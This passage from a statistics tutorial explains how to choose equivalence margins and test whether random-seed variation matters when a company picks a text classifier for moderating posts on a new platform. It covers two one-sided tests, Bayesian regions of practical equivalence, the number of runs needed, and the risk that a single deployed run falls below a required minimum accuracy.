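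A change in the mix can also reverse the ranking of two seeds. Suppose seed A has a true accuracy of 94.2 percent on familiar posts and 81.5 percent on new ones, while seed B has 94.0 and 82.5 percent. Seed A is better overall only if fewer than about 17 percent of posts come from the new platform. If the company cannot predict whether the share will be above or below that, it should report the difference for a range of plausible shares. If the better seed changes within that range, the company could use a different classifier for each platform or choose again once it knows the mix.

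## Setting a margin and reaching a verdict

Two random seeds typically differ by 0.72 points on the new platform, or 72 posts in every 10,000. Whether that matters depends on the margin, the smallest difference that would change the company's decision. The company has to set the margin before seeing the results, and can't derive it from statistics. *baymedr*, a paper describing software for analysing trials, leaves the choice to regulators or experts in the field.

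### Where a margin can come from

The most direct method is to work out what errors cost. Suppose that finding a better seed would cost $C$, that the classifier will judge $N$ posts before the company replaces it, and that each mistake costs $c$. The search pays for itself only if it raises accuracy by more than

$$\delta = \frac{C}{N\,c}$$

If the new platform receives 100,000 posts a day for a year, each mistake costs 5 cents and the search costs 36,500 dollars, the margin is 2 points, or 200 posts in 10,000. Doctors also tie margins to consequences. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, where the margin is 9 millimetres because patients start to report feeling "slightly better" at that point.

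A margin based on costs is easy to manipulate by changing the cost estimates. At 10 cents per mistake, the company's margin would fall to 1 point. If the company counts its moderators' time but leaves out the harm to people who receive threats, the margin will be too wide.

Sometimes a contract or a regulator requires a minimum accuracy. If the classifier must get at least 80 percent of the new platform's posts right, an average run at 82 percent is 2 points above the minimum. Outsiders can check this requirement, and it guards against the outcome the company most wants to avoid. But someone can set the minimum just below the current model's accuracy. Differences above the minimum also don't count, so seeds that score 80.1 and 84.0 percent both pass, although the second gets 390 more posts right in every 10,000. The company learns how much room there is only when it sees the average score,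 so it has to fix the minimum in advance.

A margin can also be the smallest gain that would change a choice between methods. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* compares two ways of training an image model, scored by how well the model separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. One method was harder to implement and tune, and the researchers judged that a gain below 0.01 in AUC would not justify the extra work. They acknowledge that they chose this margin while analysing the data.

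Researchers who are not facing such a decision may borrow a margin from earlier work. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures* takes its margin from the low end of previously reported effects. In machine learning, borrowing a margin leaves room for selective citation. Someone could make seed differences look harmless by citing the largest published gains, or alarming by citing the smallest, which may themselves be noise.

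Another option is to use a conventional margin. *Time for a change* (2016) treats two classifiers as practically equivalent if their average accuracies differ by less than 1 point, while *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* (2019) uses 0.5 points. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) also uses 1 point but notes that no limits are uniquely correct. A conventional margin is harder to tailor to the results, but it ignores the application. For example, a drop from 99.5 to 98.5 percent accuracy is only 1 point but triples the number of mistakes.

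### Margins that reward a weak experiment

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that psychologists who have no practical or theoretical basis for a margin can use the smallest effect they have the resources to study reliably. With 100 people in each of two groups, that is a difference of about 0.41 standard deviations.

Applied to training runs, this rule gives less careful experiments, those with fewer runs, a wider margin. If the company compared two recipes with an observed seed spread of 0.90 points each, the margin would be about 0.7 points with 30 runs of each recipe and 2.2 points with three. Lakens accepts that such a margin cannot show that an effect is too small to matter.

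Margins in standard deviations cause a similar problem. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* defaults to a margin of 0.10 standard deviations because the researchers found no practical basis for choosing one. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* uses 0.6, and every comparison passed. If the company set its margin as a multiple of the spread between seeds, a recipe whose results varied twice as much would get a margin twice as wide. A margin in points avoids this.

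### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two recipes differ by at least the margin $\delta$, whereas an ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that they are equally good. Schuirmann published the standard equivalence procedure in 1987 for drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

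Let $\hat{d}$ be the observed difference between the recipes' average scores and SE its standard error. The procedure uses two one-sided tests:

$$t_L = \frac{\hat{d} + \delta}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\hat{d} - \delta}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

A large positive $t_L$ is evidence that the true difference is above $-\delta$, and a large negative $t_U$ is evidence that it is below $\delta$. The recipes count as equivalent only if both tests are significant. When each test uses the 5 percent level, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most about 5 percent, because the true difference cannot be both below $-\delta$ and above $\delta$.

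Checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ gives the same answer as the two tests. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because it leaves out 5 percent on each side, one side for each test.

Lakens points out that combining this procedure with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* has an example of each, from comparisons that pair runs by seed and use small image classifiers and the MultiBERTs checkpoints.

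| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Difference | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimisers, CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | Not shown | Yes |
| Two learning rates, MNLI | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| Two learning rates, SST-2 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | Yes | Not shown |
| Two lengths of pretraining, RTE | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | Not shown | Not shown |

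*Differences and intervals are in points. SST-2 tests whether a model can recognise positive and negative opinions, and RTE is a small test of sentence inference.*

On MNLI, the learning rate made a real difference, but it was too small to matter at this margin. On SST-2, the interval extends past the margin by only 0.01 points. With a 2-point margin, the two learning rates would count as equivalent. A reader who sees only "not equivalent" would miss how close the result was.

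### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* describes a system that examines a picture through a series of crops. On ImageNet-R, the researchers trained three versions with three seeds each. The detail version processes the centre of each crop in finer detail. The blur version also blurs the edges of wide crops, and the early-stopping version adds a rule for when to stop taking crops.

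| Comparison | Mean difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Smallest margin that would show equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur minus detail | 0.100 | −0.622 to 0.822 | −0.39 to 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Early stopping minus blur | −0.133 | −1.168 to 0.901 | −0.84 to 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Early stopping minus detail | −0.033 | −1.786 to 1.719 | −1.22 to 1.16 | 1.22 |

*All figures are in points. The last two columns are calculated from the reported intervals.*

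None of the differences is significant, because every interval includes zero. The average scores of the early-stopping and detail versions differ by only about one picture on a test set of 3,000, but the interval for that difference is the widest, so either version could be better by more than a point.

The researchers set no margin for this comparison. Elsewhere in the paper they count leads below 0.1 points, or three pictures in 3,000, as ties, and all three intervals are far too wide to show equivalence at that level. If they had fixed a margin of 1 point in advance, two of the three comparisons would have passed at the 5 percent level, but choosing that margin now would mean choosing it after seeing the results.

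Even if the versions were exactly equal, an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 0.1 points would require about 70 seeds to compare blur with detail and more than 400 to compare early stopping with detail. These estimates are rough because they are based on only three seeds. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ImageNet-R, so the study measures variation on familiar data.

A small experiment can have almost no chance of showing equivalence. The comparison of two training methods with a margin of 0.01 in AUC used two runs of each. The averages differed by only 0.006, but the 90 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. In the researchers' simulation, an experiment of that size would show equivalence only about 3 percent of the time. They estimate that raising that chance to 80 percent would take 12 runs of each method if the two were exactly equal, and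 about 42 if the true difference matched the observed one.

For two equally good recipes with observed seed spread $s$, the approximate number of runs of each that gives an 80 percent chance is

$$K \approx 17.1\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With a spread of 0.90 points, the company would need about 14 runs of each recipe to show equivalence within 1 point and 56 to show it within half a point.

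If $s$ comes from a small pilot, the formula often gives too few runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* tests this with 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in seed. Experiments planned from pilots with five runs per group succeeded 60 to 66 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. Replacing the pilot variance with its upper 80 percent confidence limit raised the success rate to 78 to 80 percent but required about 50 percent more runs.

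### The region of practical equivalence

Analysts can also use a margin in a Bayesian analysis. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of the difference are before the experiment, and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$ is called the region of practical equivalence. The share of the posterior inside that range is the probability that the difference is too small to matter.

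*Time for a change* compares naive Bayes, a simple classifier, with a refinement of it called AODE, and counts differences within 1 point as practically equivalent. The probability that naive Bayes was worse by more than a point was 79 percent, and the probability that it was better by more than a point was 13 percent. The probability of practical equivalence was about 9 percent (the three figures don't sum to 100 because of rounding). A significance test doesn't give these probabilities, but they depend on the prior as well as the data.

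Kruschke turns the region into a decision rule in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation*. The rule uses the highest density interval, which contains the 95 percent of the posterior where probability density is highest. If the interval lies entirely within the region, the analyst accepts that the difference is practically zero. If it lies entirely outside, the analyst rejects that claim, and if the two partly overlap, the analyst withholds judgement.

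Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, show that this rule can give different answers for the same data. In their invented example, a hamster correctly judges whether cheese is safe 32 times out of 47. The interval for its probability of success runs from 0.542 to 0.800, outside the region of 0.47 to 0.53 that counts as guessing. When success is expressed as odds, the interval runs from 1.02 to 3.61 and overlaps the same region, which converts to 0.887 to 1.128. A researcher using probabilities would therefore conclude that the hamster does better than chance, but one using odds would have to wait for more data.

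The same thing could happen if one analyst used the standard deviation of seed differences and another used the variance. Etz and colleagues recommend an interval that leaves out equal probability at each end, because converting its limits to another scale gives the same limits as calculating them on that scale. The company's chi-squared intervals leave out 2.5 percent at each end, so the company's verdict does not depend on whether it reports the variance, the spread or the typical gap.

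### Three margins for the example

The company wants to know whether the choice of seed matters, which is a question about the spread among many possible runs. It therefore needs a rule that connects the margin to the spread. A reasonable requirement is that at least 95 percent of pairs of seeds differ by no more than the margin. If true accuracies are normally distributed with genuine spread $\sigma$, 95 percent of the differences between two seeds are smaller than

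$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$$

The requirement holds if $\sigma$ is no larger than the margin divided by 2.77. The company compares this limit with its 95 percent interval for the genuine spread:

- If the whole interval is below the limit, the differences between seeds are negligible.
- If the whole interval is above the limit, they are important.
- If the limit falls inside the interval, the result is undecided.

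| Margin | Posts in 10,000 | Limit on the spread | 50 seeds, 2,000 posts (0.41 to 0.93) | 10 seeds, 20,000 posts (0.42 to 1.2) | 10 seeds, 2,000 posts (0 to 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100 | 0.36 | Important | Important | Undecided |
| 2 points | 200 | 0.72 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3 points | 300 | 1.08 | Negligible | Undecided | Undecided |

*Limits and intervals are in points. The limit of 0.72 is the same as the typical gap only by coincidence.*

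With 50 seeds, the same data give three verdicts, depending on the margin. With the original ten seeds and 2,000 posts, the company cannot reach a verdict at any of these margins. The interval includes zero, but at its upper limit of 1.5 points, one pair of seeds in 20 would differ by more than 4.2 points. Labelling ten times as many posts would show that the spread is important at a 1-point margin, but ten runs would still be too few to show that it is negligible at 3 points.

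This rule uses a 95 percent interval, so it is stricter than the usual equivalence test at the 5 percent level, which corresponds to a 90 percent interval. With 50 seeds, the 90 percent interval is 0.45 to 0.88, which gives the same three verdicts. But at a margin of 2.5 points, the limit would be 0.90, so the differences would count as negligible with the 90 percent interval but undecided with the 95 percent one.

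The company should also fix the share of pairs in advance, because it affects the verdict. Requiring only the typical gap to be within the margin would raise the limit for a 1-point margin from 0.36 to 0.89 and change the verdict with 50 seeds from important to undecided.

We can still learn from an undecided result. With a prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of the observed variance, the probability that the spread is small enough for a 2-point margin is 71 percent based on the 50 runs and 53 percent based on ten runs.

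More runs may not settle the matter at a reasonable cost. If the estimate stayed at 0.64 points, the company would need about 500 seeds before the upper limit fell below 0.72. A better choice is a precaution that helps either way, such as testing the chosen classifier on more posts from the new platform or having three classifiers vote.

These verdicts apply to a classifier that judges only posts from the new platform. If it judges posts from a mix of platforms, the company should use the genuine spread weighted by each platform's share of the posts.

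### When only one model will be deployed

The average over seeds is the right measure if the company retrains often and cares about long-run performance. If it trains one classifier and keeps it for a year, its users get the accuracy of that one run, so the chance of an unacceptable run may matter more than the average.

Suppose the minimum is 80 percent and the company has to choose between two recipes:

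| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 82.0% | 82.5% |
| Genuine seed spread | 0.64 points | 1.5 points |
| Chance that a run is below 80% | 0.1% | 4.8% |

*The chances assume that accuracies are normally distributed.*

Recipe B makes 50 fewer mistakes per 10,000 posts on average, but about one in 21 of its runs is unacceptable, compared with one in 1,100 for recipe A. If the company has no labelled posts from the new platform, recipe A is the safer choice. If the company can test each run and discard the bad ones, recipe B may be better.

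The chance of an unacceptable run also depends on recipe A's mean accuracy, which the company doesn't know exactly. The 2,000 test posts may be easier or harder than usual for every seed. With 50 seeds, the 95 percent interval for the mean is about 80.8 to 83.2 percent. If the true mean were 80.8 percent, about one run in ten would fall below the minimum even with a spread of 0.64 points. The company would need to label more posts to narrow this interval.

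Rare failures are harder to rule out. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* warns that a test of averages can produce a finding of equivalence far too often when the runs happen to include no failures. After 50 runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 6 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent without assuming a normal distribution, the company would need about 300 runs without a failure.

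Once it has chosen a classifier, it can test that classifier directly. A score of 82.5 percent on 2,000 posts that played no part in the choice gives a 95 percent interval of about 80.8 to 84.2 percent, which is above the minimum.

### What to report

Lakens recommends that an abstract claiming equivalence also state the margin, because another researcher may care about smaller effects. A reader with a different margin needs the interval as well as the verdict. For borderline Bayesian results, *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point ("Null") Hypothesis* quotes advice to report how much of the posterior falls within regions of different widths.

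Two thresholds are enough to judge seed differences. They are the lower and upper ends of the interval for the genuine spread, each multiplied by 2.77. With 50 seeds, they are about 1.1 and 2.6 points. The differences are important if the margin is below the lower threshold and negligible if it is above the upper one.

The report should also explain how the researchers chose the test posts and which random choices varied between runs. It should give every run's score so readers can look for clusters and failures. If possible, the researchers should publish a table showing which posts each run got right, along with each post's thread and type. Readers could then recalculate the noise, allow for groups of related posts, or weight the results for their own mixture of data.

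The specimen below assumes that the company trained 40 more classifiers and that the averages and observed spreads stayed the same.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to pay for a search for a better seed for the new platform |
| Margin | 2 points (200 posts in 10,000), from the cost of errors, fixed before testing |
| Requirement | At least 95% of pairs of seeds differ by no more than the margin |
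| Runs | 50, with none excluded |
| What varied | Fine-tuning seed only, with the same language model and training posts |
| Test posts | 2,000, drawn individually at random from the new platform |
| Mean accuracy | 82.0% (95% interval 80.8 to 83.2) |
| Lowest and highest run | 80.1% and 84.0%, with no separate cluster |
| Observed seed spread | 0.90 points |
| Mean per-example variance | 0.08, equivalent to a noise spread of 0.63 points |
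| Genuine seed spread | 0.64 points (95% interval 0.41 to 0.93) |
| Typical gap | 0.72 points (72 posts in 10,000) |
| Familiar posts, for comparison | Mean accuracy 94.0%, genuine seed spread 0.10 points (95% interval 0 to 0.18) |
| Verdict | Undecided at 2 points |
| Verdict at other margins | Important below about 1.1 points, negligible above about 2.6 |
| Not covered | Other platforms, other language models, newly collected training posts |
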